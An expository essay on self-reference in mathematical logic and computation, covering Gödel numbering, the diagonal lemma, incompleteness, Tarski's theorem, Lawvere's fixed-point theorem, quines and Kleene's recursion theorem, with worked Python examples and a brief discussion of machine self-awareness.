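# Diagonalization, the recursion theorem and Löb's theorem: how a machine can represent and reason about itself

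## What must one know about proofs, programs and codes?

Diagonalization, the recursion theorem and Löb's theorem belong to the study of self-reference in mathematical logic. Diagonalization means applying something to its own description, for instance by running a program with its own text as input. Kurt Gödel used it in 1931 to construct a sentence of arithmetic that is true if and only if it has no proof in a given system, and logicians call the general form of his construction the diagonal lemma. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 extends the idea to programs. For anything that can be computed from a program's text, there is a program that computes it from its own text. Löb's theorem of 1955 concerns systems that prove things about their own proofs, and it severely limits what they can prove about their own reliability.

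So a program can have a complete description of itself, but it is less clear what the program knows as a result. In *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, lecture notes for computer science students, Stephen Fenner (2024) responds to the old objection that machines cannot act like humans because only humans are self-aware. Fenner replies that "machines actually can be made self-aware", and offers Kleene's theorem as the proof. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) are more careful in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They use the same theorem to construct a program that simulates its own source code, but point out that this does not show that any existing language model does so. They interpret the experiments as showing that current models have only "quasi-introspection", a partial monitoring of themselves without full access to their own workings.

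A machine can have a complete description of itself if the description is outside the machine. The computer scientist John Case explains in *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference* that a complete model inside the machine would have to contain a model of itself, and so on without end, but no machine is infinite. The University of Delaware's page *Machine Self-Reference* illustrates his solution with a robot that has a transparent front and stands before a mirror and a writing board. The robot sees its own mechanism in the mirror, copies the diagram onto the board, correcting for the reversal, and can then compute with the diagram as with any other data. Ordinary programs have no mirror, but Kleene's theorem shows that a program can compute its own description instead. Fenner notes that such a program does this in the first part of its run, rather than starting out with the description.

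### Proofs

A formal system has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure be able to tell whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, derives B from A and "if A then B". A machine can therefore check a proof line by line without understanding the subject.

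Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system for the natural numbers. Its language has a symbol for zero, a stroke that means "the next number after", and signs for addition and multiplication, so that 0′ is one and 0′′ is two. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, and they suffice for a proof that one and one make two:

0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ = 0′′

Further axioms treat multiplication in the same way and fix basic facts about the stroke, such as that 0 is not x′ for any number x. The last principle is induction: if 0 has a property, and x′ has it whenever x does, then every number has it. Without induction, the axioms prove 0 + x = x for each particular number x, but not the general statement that it holds for all x. Induction is an infinite set of axioms, one for each property that a formula can express. Having infinitely many axioms is not a problem, because checking whether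 a given sentence is one of them is routine.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is worthless, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. PA proves that 0 and 0′ differ, so it is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 0′.

A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but the converse fails. For example, ordinary logic with the single extra axiom 0′ + 0′ = 0′′′ is consistent, because its signs can be interpreted so that the axiom holds, for instance with every term naming the same object. But it is unsound as a theory of the natural numbers, since 1 + 1 is not 3.

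The usual axioms of set theory prove that PA is sound, although anyone who accepts that proof is trusting set theory instead. Fenner's remark that almost everyone believes PA is sound and nobody can prove it therefore needs a qualification. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, the theorem does not rule out a proof in another system. This pattern, in which a stronger system can prove a system reliable but the system itself cannot, recurs wherever a machine has to judge its own reasoning.

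### Formulas as numbers

PA has numbers as its only subject. To make it deal with formulas and proofs, one has to turn these into numbers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* sets out a standard way. First give each symbol a number: 1 for the zero sign, 2 for the stroke, 3 for +, 4 for ×, 5 for =, 9 for the negation sign ¬, 11 for the first variable, and so on. The formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Then take the first few primes, raise each to the corresponding power, and multiply:

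2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430

So 2430 is the code number of 0 = 0. Since every number above 1 splits into primes in just one way, one can also recover an expression from its code number. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and hence the expression 0′. Many numbers don't code any expression, and a mechanical test can identify those too. A proof is a sequence of formulas, and the same method gives it a code number.

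Facts about formulas now become facts about numbers. A number that codes an expression is divisible by 2 but not by 4 exactly when the expression begins with the zero sign. Putting ¬ in front of a formula moves every other symbol one place along, so negation becomes an operation on numbers. It takes 2430, the code of 0 = 0, to 2⁹ × 3¹ × 5⁵ × 7¹ = 33,600,000. Substitution is also an operation on numbers. The formula x = 0 has the code 2,488,320, and replacing x with the zero sign gives 2430. PA can carry out all of this arithmetic, though it is tedious.

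One can write a formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the code number of a proof, in PA, of the formula with code number y. The provability predicate Prov(y) abbreviates "there is a number x such that Prf(x, y)". For a sentence P, logicians write □P for Prov applied to P's code number, which expresses the claim that P is provable. Checking a supposed proof takes a finite number of steps, but a search through all possible proofs may go on for ever if the sentence has none.

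The consistency of PA is now a statement of arithmetic. The formula 0 = 0′ has the code number 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7² = 119,070, so PA is consistent if and only if no number x satisfies Prf(x, 119,070).

The choice of code is arbitrary, as long as one keeps to it. Under a different numbering of the symbols, 2430 would stand for some other expression or for none. A number describes a formula or a machine only relative to a code.

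### Programs as texts

A program is also a text, so it has a code number, which logicians call its index. Kleene and his successors used numbers because they were looking for the limits of computation and did not care about speed. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, calls codes built from prime powers quite impractical for a real computer and stores programs as structured text instead. The theorems hold for both representations, and "source code" can mean the text or its number.

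Different programs can compute the same function. Adding an idle line to a program changes its index but not its outputs, so every computable function has infinitely many indices. Knowing a program's source code therefore means knowing something much more specific than what the program computes. It may also be less useful, since the program's behaviour is not obvious from its text.

The universal machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, connects the two. It is a single program that takes the text of any program p together with an input d, and does what p would do on d:

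universal(p, d) = p(d)

The equals sign also means that if p never finishes, the universal machine doesn't either. Jones describes the idea in programmers' terms as a "self-interpreter", an interpreter written in the language it interprets. An example is a Python program that runs other Python programs given to it as text files.

The remaining tool has the forbidding name of s-m-n theorem. Suppose that a program takes two inputs and one of them is already known. One can then write the known value into the program and get a new program that needs only the other input. Here is a program that adds two numbers:

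```
read n, x
write x + n
```

Writing in the value 5 for n gives three lines:

```
read x
n := 5
write x + n
```

The theorem adds that a program can do this rewriting, for every program and every value. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, φᵢ is the function that the program with index i computes, and there is a function s, itself computable, such that

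φₛ₍ᵢ,ₓ₎(y) ≃ φᵢ(x, y)

for all i, x and y. The sign ≃ means that both sides give the same value or neither gives any. (The letters m and n in the name count the inputs that one fixes and the inputs that one leaves open.) The function s never runs the program it works on. It only edits the text, so it always finishes, even if the program would run for ever. Jones points out that software engineers use the same operation to speed programs up, under the name of partial evaluation.

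The s-m-n theorem does for programs what substitution does for formulas. In both cases, one fills a blank in a text with a value, and the code number of the result can be computed from that value and the code number of the original text. The value can be any number, including the original text's own code number. The diagonal lemma and the recursion theorem both use this fact.

### Using and quoting

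When a program's text goes into another program as a value, the second program must hold the text as data rather than run it immediately. In Jones's notation, the inserted line reads q := 's, where the quotation mark means that the machine should take s as it stands. Most programming languages have the same device. The expression 2 + 2 evaluates to 4, while "2 + 2" is a string of five characters, counting the spaces.

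Philosophers call this the distinction between use and mention. Putting quotation marks around a word makes an expression that refers to the word itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its discussion of quotation. Aristotle was a philosopher, while "Aristotle" is a word with nine letters. Even careful writers often miss the distinction. Simon Fraser University's *use and mention* quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that snow and other objects "receive the name white". Mill meant the name, not the colour, so strict usage would put "white" in its own quotation marks.

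In arithmetic, code numbers act like quotation marks. The formula 0 = 0 is a claim about zero, and the numeral for 2430 names that formula. PA can prove the formula, and it can also prove statements about the number 2430, which is a different activity. For programs, the universal machine goes from mention back to use by taking a program's text as data and running it.

The distinction also matters for anything that has beliefs. Perlis observes in *Consciousness as Self-Function* that one can change the expression "this is a dog" to "this is a wolf" at will, but cannot so easily change the dog. An agent that can quote its own beliefs can treat them as things inside itself that may be wrong about the world. Without quotation or something like it, the agent could hardly recognize an error as its own.

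### Three grades of self-knowledge

"The machine has its own source code" can mean several things, and the dispute over Fenner's claim is about which of them the theorems prove.

Self-description is the least demanding notion. It requires only that some text or number inside the system in fact describes the system. A library's computer may hold, among a million files, the source code of the software it runs on. The computer then has a self-description even if no person or program ever opens that file. A quine, a program that takes no input and prints its own source code, produces a perfect self-description and does nothing further with it.

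A self-model is a self-description that the system uses to predict or change its own behaviour. Case uses the term more broadly, counting the robot's diagram on the board as a "low-level" self-model even before the robot uses it. Case contrasts this with higher-level self-models such as "I compute a strictly increasing function", which a machine may be able to prove from its diagram, given a strong enough mathematical theory. Case also cites robots that Bongard, Zykov and Lipson described in 2006, which used models of their own bodies to keep moving after damage. Those models meet the stricter definition, since how well the robots moved depended on the models' accuracy.

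Self-locating knowledge is the knowledge that a given description is a description of oneself. Perlis illustrates what is special about it with a robot called Ralph, whose store of sentences includes "Sue is Canadian" and "Ralph is American". The second sentence is about Ralph, but Ralph does not yet take it to be about *itself* any more than the sentence about Sue. Replacing "Ralph" with "I" does not help unless the machine treats "I" in a special way. Linking "I" to the robot's own body is a start, because Ralph can then order a spare part for its broken arm, but Perlis objects that it could order an arm for Sue in the same way. Further sentences, such as "I am Ralph" or "'I' means the robot with this serial number", only add descriptions that Ralph must still connect to itself. An AI system trained on mathematics alone would have at least as much difficulty, since it might come across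 its own code number with no way to tell whose number it was.

Perlis goes on to identify a strong kind of self-reference with consciousness. That is a much larger claim, and one can ask about self-awareness without accepting it. Here, self-awareness means a self-model combined with self-locating knowledge, with or without conscious experience.

In an exercise in Fenner's notes, the student has to write a program that reads a text file and prints "That's me!" if the file matches the program's own source code, and "Nope, not me" otherwise. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists, and the program is always right about the text. But if two computers run it on a file containing its source code, both print "That's me!", and nothing in either output depends on which computer produced it.

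## How can a sentence of arithmetic speak about itself?

A program can compare a file with its own text, but a sentence of PA can only make a claim about numbers. To refer to itself, it has to make a claim about its own code number, and it can't do this by containing the numeral for that number. The numeral for a number n is a zero sign followed by n strokes, so any sentence containing it has more than n symbols. In the prime-power code, the code number of such a sentence is a product of more than n primes, so it is larger than n. Gödel's way around this obstacle goes back to an argument of Georg Cantor's about infinite lists.

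### Cantor's table

In 1891 Cantor showed that some infinite collections are too large to list. The collection of all sets of natural numbers is one of them. Suppose someone proposes a list of these sets, beginning with the even numbers, the numbers above 1, all numbers, and the set containing only 0 and 1. Write 1 where a number belongs to a set and 0 where it doesn't:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
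| S₀ | **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| S₁ | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | … |
| S₂ | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | … |
| S₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | … |

The diagonal reads 1, 0, 1, 0. Swapping the 0s and 1s gives 0, 1, 0, 1, which describes a set that contains 1 and 3 but not 0 or 2. However the list continues, this set differs from each Sₖ on whether it contains k. If the set were row k, its entry in column k would have to be the opposite of itself.

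Nothing in the table refers to anything yet. Yanofsky points out in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* that the diagonal is only the simplest choice of entries to change. One can change a different entry in each column, as long as every row gets changed somewhere.

Cantor's argument also applies to formulas. A formula with one free variable, such as "x is even", has a blank that a numeral can fill, and it is true of some numbers and false of others. In a table whose rows are these formulas, in order of their code numbers, and whose columns are the same code numbers, the diagonal shows whether each formula is true of its own code number. By Cantor's argument, no formula is true of precisely those code numbers whose formulas are *not* true of them.

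### Smullyan's printing machine

The logician Raymond Smullyan invented a toy language in which this self-application takes only a few symbols. The blog post *gödel's incompleteness illustrated* (2017) presents it from Smullyan's 1992 textbook. A machine prints strings made of the five symbols ~, P, N, ( and ). The norm of a string X is the string X(X). Four kinds of string count as sentences, where X can be any string at all:

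- P(X) means that the machine can print X.
- ~P(X) means that the machine cannot print X.
- PN(X) means that the machine can print the norm of X.
- ~PN(X) means that the machine cannot print the norm of X.

Assume the machine never prints a false sentence, and consider ~PN(~PN). It means the machine cannot print the norm of ~PN, which is ~PN(~PN), the sentence itself. If the machine printed it, the sentence would be false, contrary to the assumption. So the machine cannot print it, and the sentence is true. Its opposite, PN(~PN), is false, so the machine cannot print that either.

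Benioff (2017), in *A Simple Example of Definitions of Truth, Validity, Consistency, and Completeness*, shows by counting symbols that the language has only two sentences about their own printability. If ~PN(X) is the same string as X(X), then X has three symbols, which gives the sentence above. If PN(X) is the same string as X(X), then X has two symbols, which gives PN(PN). This sentence is true if the machine can print it and false if it can't, so assuming that the machine prints only true sentences doesn't settle which. Self-reference alone therefore doesn't make a sentence unprintable or paradoxical.

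Smullyan later found an even shorter language, which Kurahashi and Tominaga (2024) define precisely in *Smullyan's truth and provability*. A sentence is a predicate H followed by a string X, and it means that X has the property H. The prefix r stands for "repeat", so if X is itself a predicate, rHX means that XX has the property H. Replacing X with rH gives the sentence rHrH, which is true if and only if rHrH has the property H. This works for every predicate in the language, whereas in the printing machine's language it works only for printability.

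### The diagonal lemma

Smullyan could give his languages a sign for repetition, but PA has no such sign, so the repetition has to be an operation on code numbers. Take the formula with code number n, replace its free variable with the numeral for n, and let d(n) be the code number of the resulting sentence. (If n isn't the code number of a formula with one free variable, let d(n) be 0.) For example, the formula x = 0 has the code number 2,488,320, so d(2,488,320) is the code number of the false sentence 2,488,320 = 0. Written out, that sentence has 2,488,323 symbols, so its code number is a product of powers of that many primes, which is enormous but routine to compute.

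The lemma is as follows. For every formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence G, with code number g, such that PA proves

G ↔ F(g)

where ↔ means "if and only if". The proof constructs G in three steps:

1. Let A(x) be the formula F(d(x)).
2. Let a be the code number of A(x).
3. Let G be the sentence A(a).

G is the sentence F(d(a)), by the first step. The number d(a) is, by definition, the code number of the sentence we get by putting the numeral for a in place of x in A(x). That sentence is A(a), which is G, so d(a) = g. PA can prove this equation by calculation. Replacing d(a) with g turns F(d(a)) into F(g), so PA proves that G holds if and only if F(g) does.

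PA has no symbol for d, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* uses a formula D(x, y) that is true when y = d(x). Such a formula exists because arithmetic can express every computable function. A(x) then becomes "there is a y such that D(x, y) and F(y)". PA proves that g is the only number y for which D(a, y) holds, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The lemma also holds for Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker system without induction.

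G avoids the length problem by containing the numeral for a rather than the numeral for the larger number g. W. V. Quine's version of the liar paradox, which Yanofsky quotes, uses the same method in English. Quine appends the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" to its own quotation. The resulting sentence doesn't mention itself by name, but it describes how to construct a sentence, and anyone who follows the description gets the same sentence back.

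Self-reference can be made more direct by changing the language or the coding. Kripke (2020), in *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference*, observes that we can give the name "Jack" to the string of words "Jack is short". Likewise, we can add to PA a new constant c and an axiom that equates c with the code number of the sentence "c is unprovable". The enlarged system proves nothing new in the language of PA, and Gödel's theorem follows for both systems. Kripke also describes an unusual coding in which some formulas contain the numerals for their own code numbers.

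The lemma does not determine whether G is true. Suppose F(x) is "x is even". In the prime-power code every expression has an even number, because the first prime is 2, so G is true and PA proves it. Kripke mentions a variant that starts from the prime 3, which makes every code number odd, so the same recipe gives a false sentence. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023) remark in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* that there is little hope of a stable answer for sentences of this kind.

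### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

Let F(x) be ¬Prov(x), the formula for "x is not the code number of a provable sentence". The lemma then gives a sentence G for which PA proves

G ↔ ¬□G

Suppose PA proves G. Then some number codes a proof of G. The proof can be checked line by line within PA, so PA proves □G. By the equivalence, PA also proves ¬G and is therefore inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, which means that ¬□G is true, and so is G.

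Suppose instead that PA proves ¬G, and hence □G, which means "there is a number x such that x codes a proof of G". If PA is consistent, it has no proof of G, so it also proves, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number does not code a proof of G. This is odd but not a contradiction, because no single proof can cover all the infinitely many cases. To rule it out, we must assume that PA is 1-consistent, meaning that it never falsely proves "there is a number x such that…" when a machine can check the condition on x. Any sound system is 1-consistent. PA with ¬G added as an axiom shows that consistency alone isn't enough. If PA is consistent, so is this larger system, but it proves that G has a proof in PA when there is none.

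So if PA is 1-consistent, it proves neither G nor ¬G and is therefore incomplete. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser weakened the assumption to plain consistency by changing the sentence. The diagonal lemma also gives a sentence R that is equivalent to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code number". Suppose PA is consistent. If it proved R, then no number smaller than the code of that proof would code a proof of ¬R. PA could prove this by checking those finitely many numbers, and so could prove ¬R. If instead it proved ¬R, it could prove in the same way that no number up to the code of that proof codes a proof of R. Any proof of R would then have a larger code number than this proof of ¬R, so PA could prove R. Either way PA would be inconsistent, so it proves neither R nor ¬R.

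Adding G to the axioms gives a system that proves G in one line, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the common view that the theorem shows some truths can never be proved. The new system has its own Gödel sentence, as does every further system built this way. The argument that G is true also assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem.

### Tarski's theorem on truth

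PA has a formula for provability. Alfred Tarski's theorem states that it has none for truth. A truth formula True(x) would have to satisfy, for every sentence P with code number p,

True(p) ↔ P

and PA would have to prove each of these equivalences. Apply the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x). It gives a sentence L, with code number l, for which PA proves L ↔ ¬True(l). Since PA also proves True(l) ↔ L, it proves that L holds if and only if L does not, which is a contradiction. The only assumption is that PA is consistent.

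A second version of the theorem, which doesn't involve proof, is that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of true sentences. This version needs no assumption about PA's reliability, because L and ¬True(l) express the same claim about the same number and are therefore equivalent.

The second version leads quickly to incompleteness. A formula defines the provable sentences and no formula defines the true ones, so the two collections differ. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then some truth has no proof in PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel reached the result this way in 1930, before Tarski's work on truth. But the argument requires soundness and doesn't produce an example of an unprovable truth. It also depends on the notion of truth, which some philosophers around Gödel in Vienna distrusted, and he worked hard to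 keep it out of the published proof. That proof used self-reference only for provability, and the general lemma seems to be due to Rudolf Carnap in 1934.

Kurahashi and Tominaga find an even closer connection in Smullyan's later language and its variants. There, Tarski's theorem, that no predicate names exactly the true sentences, is equivalent to a form of Gödel's theorem, that every predicate naming only true sentences leaves out a true one.

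### Lawvere's common form

F. William Lawvere proved in 1969 that Cantor's argument and the diagonal lemma both follow from one theorem, even though the first shows that something cannot exist and the second produces a sentence that does. In *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, reprinted with a new commentary, Lawvere (2006) explains that he aimed to "demystify" the results of Gödel and Tarski. The original paper uses category theory, an abstract theory of functions and how they combine, but Yanofsky restates the theorem in terms that fit Cantor's table.

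Take a table whose rows and columns have the same labels, and let f(t, s) be the entry in column t of row s. Let α be any operation that turns entries into entries. Applying α along the diagonal gives a new row g:

g(t) = α(f(t, t))

Suppose that g is already in the table, as row s. Then g(t) = f(t, s) for every t, and in column s this gives

f(s, s) = g(s) = α(f(s, s))

So the entry f(s, s) is a fixed point of α, meaning that α leaves it unchanged. If α has no fixed point, then g is not in the table. If we can show that g is in the table, then α has a fixed point, and the proof shows where to find it.

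| | Labels | Entries | Operation α | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | numbers | 0 and 1 | swap 0 and 1 | no fixed point, so the new row is missing |
| Diagonal lemma | formulas with one free variable | sentences | turn P into F(p) | the new row is there, so a fixed point exists |
| Tarski | formulas with one free variable | sentences | turn P into ¬P | no fixed point, so the new row is missing |

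In the table for the diagonal lemma, the entry in the row of formula H and the column of formula B is the sentence H(b), where b is B's code number. The new row is that of A(x), the formula F(d(x)) from the proof of the lemma, and the fixed point is A(a), which is G. With negation in place of F, a fixed point would be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own negation. If PA is consistent, no such sentence exists, so the new row is not in the table. A truth formula would put it there, as the row of ¬True(d(x)), so there is no truth formula. Lawvere derives incompleteness from this, because if PA were 1-consistent and settled every sentence, Prov would satisfy the conditions for a truth formula.

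The entries have to be individual sentences, although Yanofsky counts provably equivalent sentences as one. Let F(x) be "x is less than 3000". The sentences 0 = 0 and 0′ = 0′ are both provable, so they are equivalent, but their code numbers are 2430 and 47,643,750, so F is true of the first number and false of the second. The theorem still holds if α acts on individual sentences and provably equivalent sentences count as equal only when comparing the results.

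The positive half of the theorem is useless if any operation on the entries is allowed, because some operation changes every entry whenever there are at least two different ones. It becomes useful when the operations are limited to those that a formula can express or a program can compute. The recursion theorem arises in the same way from a table of programs.

### Who notices?

*A Note on the Possibility of Self-Reference in Mathematics* (2019) quotes Gödel's description of his sentence as one that "says about itself that it is not provable". The lemma gives something weaker, a proof in PA that G and F(g) have the same truth value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, two sentences can share a truth value without sharing a meaning. For example, PA proves both that 0 = 0 and that 2430 is even, so it proves that each holds if and only if the other does. Since 2430 is the code number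 of 0 = 0, the sentence 0 = 0 is a fixed point of "x is even", but nobody would read it as a claim about its own code number.

Grabmayr and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which goes back to Georg Kreisel and Leon Henkin. A sentence ascribes a property to itself only if it has the form F(t), where t is an expression that the system proves equal to the sentence's own code number. G passes if the language has a symbol for d, because G is F(d(a)) and PA proves d(a) = g. The sentence 0 = 0 fails. But this test is also too permissive. If t occurs three times in a sentence, any one, two or all three occurrences can be treated as the self-reference, so the sentence supposedly ascribes seven properties to itself. Grabmayr and colleagues therefore also require that a uniform method produce the sentence, as Gödel's does.

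By any of these standards, G's claim is still about a number. Gödel said so in a footnote that Kripke quotes: the sentence first asserts that a certain formula is unprovable, and that formula only afterwards turns out, "so to speak by chance", to be the sentence itself. PA proves the equation d(a) = g and the equivalence G ↔ F(g), but it is the logician who chose the code who notices that g is the code number of G. If the logician changes the code so that g stands for 0 = 0, G is no longer about itself, yet every proof in PA, including the proof of G ↔ F(g), is still a proof because its symbols haven't changed.

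Benioff makes the same point about a quantum version of Smullyan's machine. An outside observer decides which strings are sentences and what they mean, and the machine has no information about either decision. The observer can be a program, which can use the code to decode g, compare the result with the text of G, and report a match. PA can prove that the program will report a match, but this theorem is also about numbers, and we again need the code to read it as a fact about G.

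## How can a program get hold of its own source code?

A program that contained its whole text between quotation marks would be longer than itself, since the quotation marks and the instructions around them are also part of the program. A sentence of PA cannot contain the numeral for its own code number for much the same reason. Gödel's solution, which also works for programs, is to store a shorter text and compute the whole from it.

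### A quine in two lines

The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a page of course notes, has this quine in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line is data. It gives the name s to a string of 20 characters, counting the line break \n as one. The second line is the instruction. When % stands between two strings, Python treats the left one as a template and inserts the right one wherever the template has %r. The inserted string appears as a programmer would type it, in quotation marks and with its line break written as \n. A %% in the template becomes a single %.

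Here s is both the template and the string that goes into it. Python copies "s = " from the template and puts the quoted form of s into the gap, which completes the first line. It then produces the second line by copying the line break and the remaining characters, turning %% into %. The output is identical to the 40-character program.

The string s has only the two characters %r where its own description would go, and the program fills that gap by using s a second time. This avoids the regress that would arise if s had to contain a description of itself. The program uses s once as directions for what to write and once as text to copy. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a machine in general can likewise hold part of its own description and infer the rest.

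### Von Neumann's automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann found this solution in the late 1940s, for machines that build copies of themselves out of loose parts. He thought that a machine with too few parts could only build machines simpler than itself, while one above some critical size could build others as complex as itself or more so. (Zhang and colleagues conjecture that AI systems must pass a similar threshold before they can keep improving themselves.)

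The automaton has three working parts and a tape. The constructor builds any machine whose description it reads from a tape. The copier duplicates a tape without interpreting it, and the controller operates the other two parts. The automaton's own tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not the tape itself. When the automaton reproduces, the controller first makes the copier duplicate the tape, then makes the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller from one of the two tapes. Finally, the controller attaches the other tape to the new machine and releases it, and the new machine can reproduce in the same way.

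Zhang and colleagues match these parts to the parts of a quine almost identical to the one above:

| Von Neumann's automaton | Python quine |
|---|---|
| tape with the description | the string s |
| constructor, which follows the description | s % s, which fills in the template |
| copier, which duplicates the tape | %r, which inserts s in quotation marks |
| controller | the print instruction |

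The quine and von Neumann's automaton also pass on mutations in the same way. Python ignores anything after # on a line, so adding the remark "# hi" to the end of the quine's second line does not affect how it runs. The output is the original quine, without the remark, because the string still describes the old second line. Adding the remark to the end of the string instead puts it in both the string and the second line of the output, and of every later generation. Likewise, the automaton's offspring inherit changes to the tape. Von Neumann's design also has room for an extra part with some other function. A change to the description of that part can pass harmlessly to the offspring, while damage to the description of the constructor, copier or controller leaves them sterile.

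The quine produces only text, which does nothing until someone runs it with a separate Python interpreter. The automaton does more, because it produces a working machine and needs only a supply of parts.

### Are all quines alike?

Programmers have written quines in many languages, and they tend to look like variations on one idea. Moss (2023), in *Algebra of Self-Expression*, tries to explain why. The explanation starts with a toy language in which programs are lists of English commands for writing on a page. One command, which we can call DIAG, replaces whatever text X is on the page with

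write "X", X

If the page has "sit" on it, for example, DIAG changes this to: write "sit", sit. Applying DIAG to its own text produces a quine:

write "DIAG", DIAG

On an empty page, the first command writes DIAG, and the second replaces this with the whole program.

Moss then studies an algebra built only from the empty program, DIAG, running one program after another, and applying one program to another. Moss proves by counting DIAGs that the only quines in this algebra are the empty program and DIAG applied to DIAG. Any nonempty quine must be DIAG applied to some program u, and running it amounts to applying u to u. Simplifying the result never reduces the number of DIAGs, so the output contains at least twice as many DIAGs as u. But a quine outputs itself, and this quine contains only one more DIAG than u. So u contains a single DIAG, and the only such program is DIAG itself.

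A language with a separate command for writing still has only one non-empty quine, but it also has programs that output each other. Moss finds exactly two such pairs. Cycles can have any length, with each program outputting the next and the last outputting the first.

These theorems are about the algebra, not Python, where adding comments or renaming the string gives endless variants of a quine. Moss also points out that common Python quines substitute into a template rather than apply a program to itself, and leaves them for later work. The uniqueness result therefore doesn't cover the two-line quine above, though it makes the resemblance among quines less surprising.

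### Kleene's theorem

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own source code in any computation, whereas a quine only prints it. *Recursion Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2025) says that programmers may pretend their language has an instruction GetSelf, which fetches the source code of the program they are writing.

The exact statement is that for every computable function g with two inputs, there is a program e such that

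φₑ(x) ≃ g(e, x)

for all x. The function g specifies what to do with a program's text and an ordinary input x, and e does this with its own text. The theorem allows g to be partial, which means that g may give no value for some inputs because the computation never ends.

The proof uses the function s from the s-m-n theorem, which writes a known value into a program in place of its first input:

1. Let a be a program that computes g(s(t, t), x) from the inputs t and x.
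2. Let e be s(a, a), the result of writing a's own text into a.

By the definition of s, running e on x is the same as running a on the inputs a and x. By the first step, this gives g(s(a, a), x), which is g(e, x).

Written out as a program, a looks like this:

```
read t, x
q := s(t, t)
write g(q, x)
```

And this is e:

```
read x
t := 'a
q := s(t, t)
write g(q, x)
```

The second line of e contains the text of a as data. The third line computes s(a, a), so from then on q holds the text of all four lines. As in the quine, the stored text is shorter than the program, and it serves both as the text with the blank and as the value that fills the blank.

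The steps match those of the diagonal lemma, with s(t, t) in place of d(n). They also fit Lawvere's table. The rows and columns are programs, and the entry in row i and column t is s(i, t), the program i with t written into it. Two programs count as equal here if they compute the same function. The operation α turns a program p into one that computes g(p, x) from x. Applying α to each entry on the diagonal gives row a, and the fixed point is the entry in row a and column a, which is e.

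Moschovakis (2010) reports in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that Kleene stated and proved the theorem in the last two lines of a section of a short note. When students asked how he had found it, Kleene replied that he just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n property. Moschovakis suspects that similar results in another formalism, the lambda calculus, guided him.

A program needs little computation to get its own text. Jones points out that the proof doesn't use the universal machine, and describes a tiny language without tests or loops that can carry out the construction in a fixed number of steps. According to Case, in any natural programming system e takes time proportional to the length of the program for g plus that program's running time. Case also mentions artificial programming systems that can compute every computable function but in which Kleene's theorem fails. By the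 proof above, such a system has no computable s.

The recursion theorem also has a version for two programs, which Fenner credits to Smullyan. For any two tasks, there are programs R and S such that R performs the first task and S the second, and each has the source code of both.

### Rogers's version

Many textbooks give the recursion theorem in a different form, due to Hartley Rogers. Let f be a computable function that turns programs into programs and is total, meaning that it always gives a result. Then there is a program e such that e and f(e) compute the same function:

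φₑ(x) ≃ universal(f(e), x)

This follows from Kleene's form if we take g(p, x) to be universal(f(p), x). Fenner also derives Kleene's form from this one. Given g, let f(p) be the program that computes g(p, x) from x, which s can produce from any program for g. A fixed point e of this f behaves like f(e), so it computes g(e, x).

Rogers's form implies that every mechanical way of editing programs leaves the behavior of at least one program unchanged. Suppose that f(p) is the program "run p and add 1 to the output". No number equals itself plus 1, so the fixed point that the theorem provides must be a program that never halts. Such a program has no output to add 1 to, so the edited program never halts either.

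Although the two forms imply each other, they suggest different things about self-knowledge. In Rogers's form, the theorem guarantees only that the programs e and f(e) behave alike. For example, if f(p) is the program "simulate p", then every program is a fixed point of f, including one that adds two numbers and never uses its own source code. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem in this form and informally describe e as a program that knows its own source code, but the equation doesn't support that description.

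Kleene's form makes the program's text an input to g, so we can choose a g whose output depends on the text, such as one that returns its length. But for some choices of g, the equation alone guarantees nothing. If g is the universal machine, for example, the equation becomes φₑ(x) ≃ universal(e, x), which again holds for every program. The proof gives more than the equation, because its third line computes the text of e whatever g then does with it.

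### Three programs

The first example recognizes its own text, as in Fenner's exercise. In Kleene's notation, g(q, x) is 1 if x = q and 0 otherwise. In Python we can adapt the quine, putting it all on one line so that the program can read its input as a single line:

```
s = 's = %r; print(input() == s %% s)'; print(input() == s % s)
```

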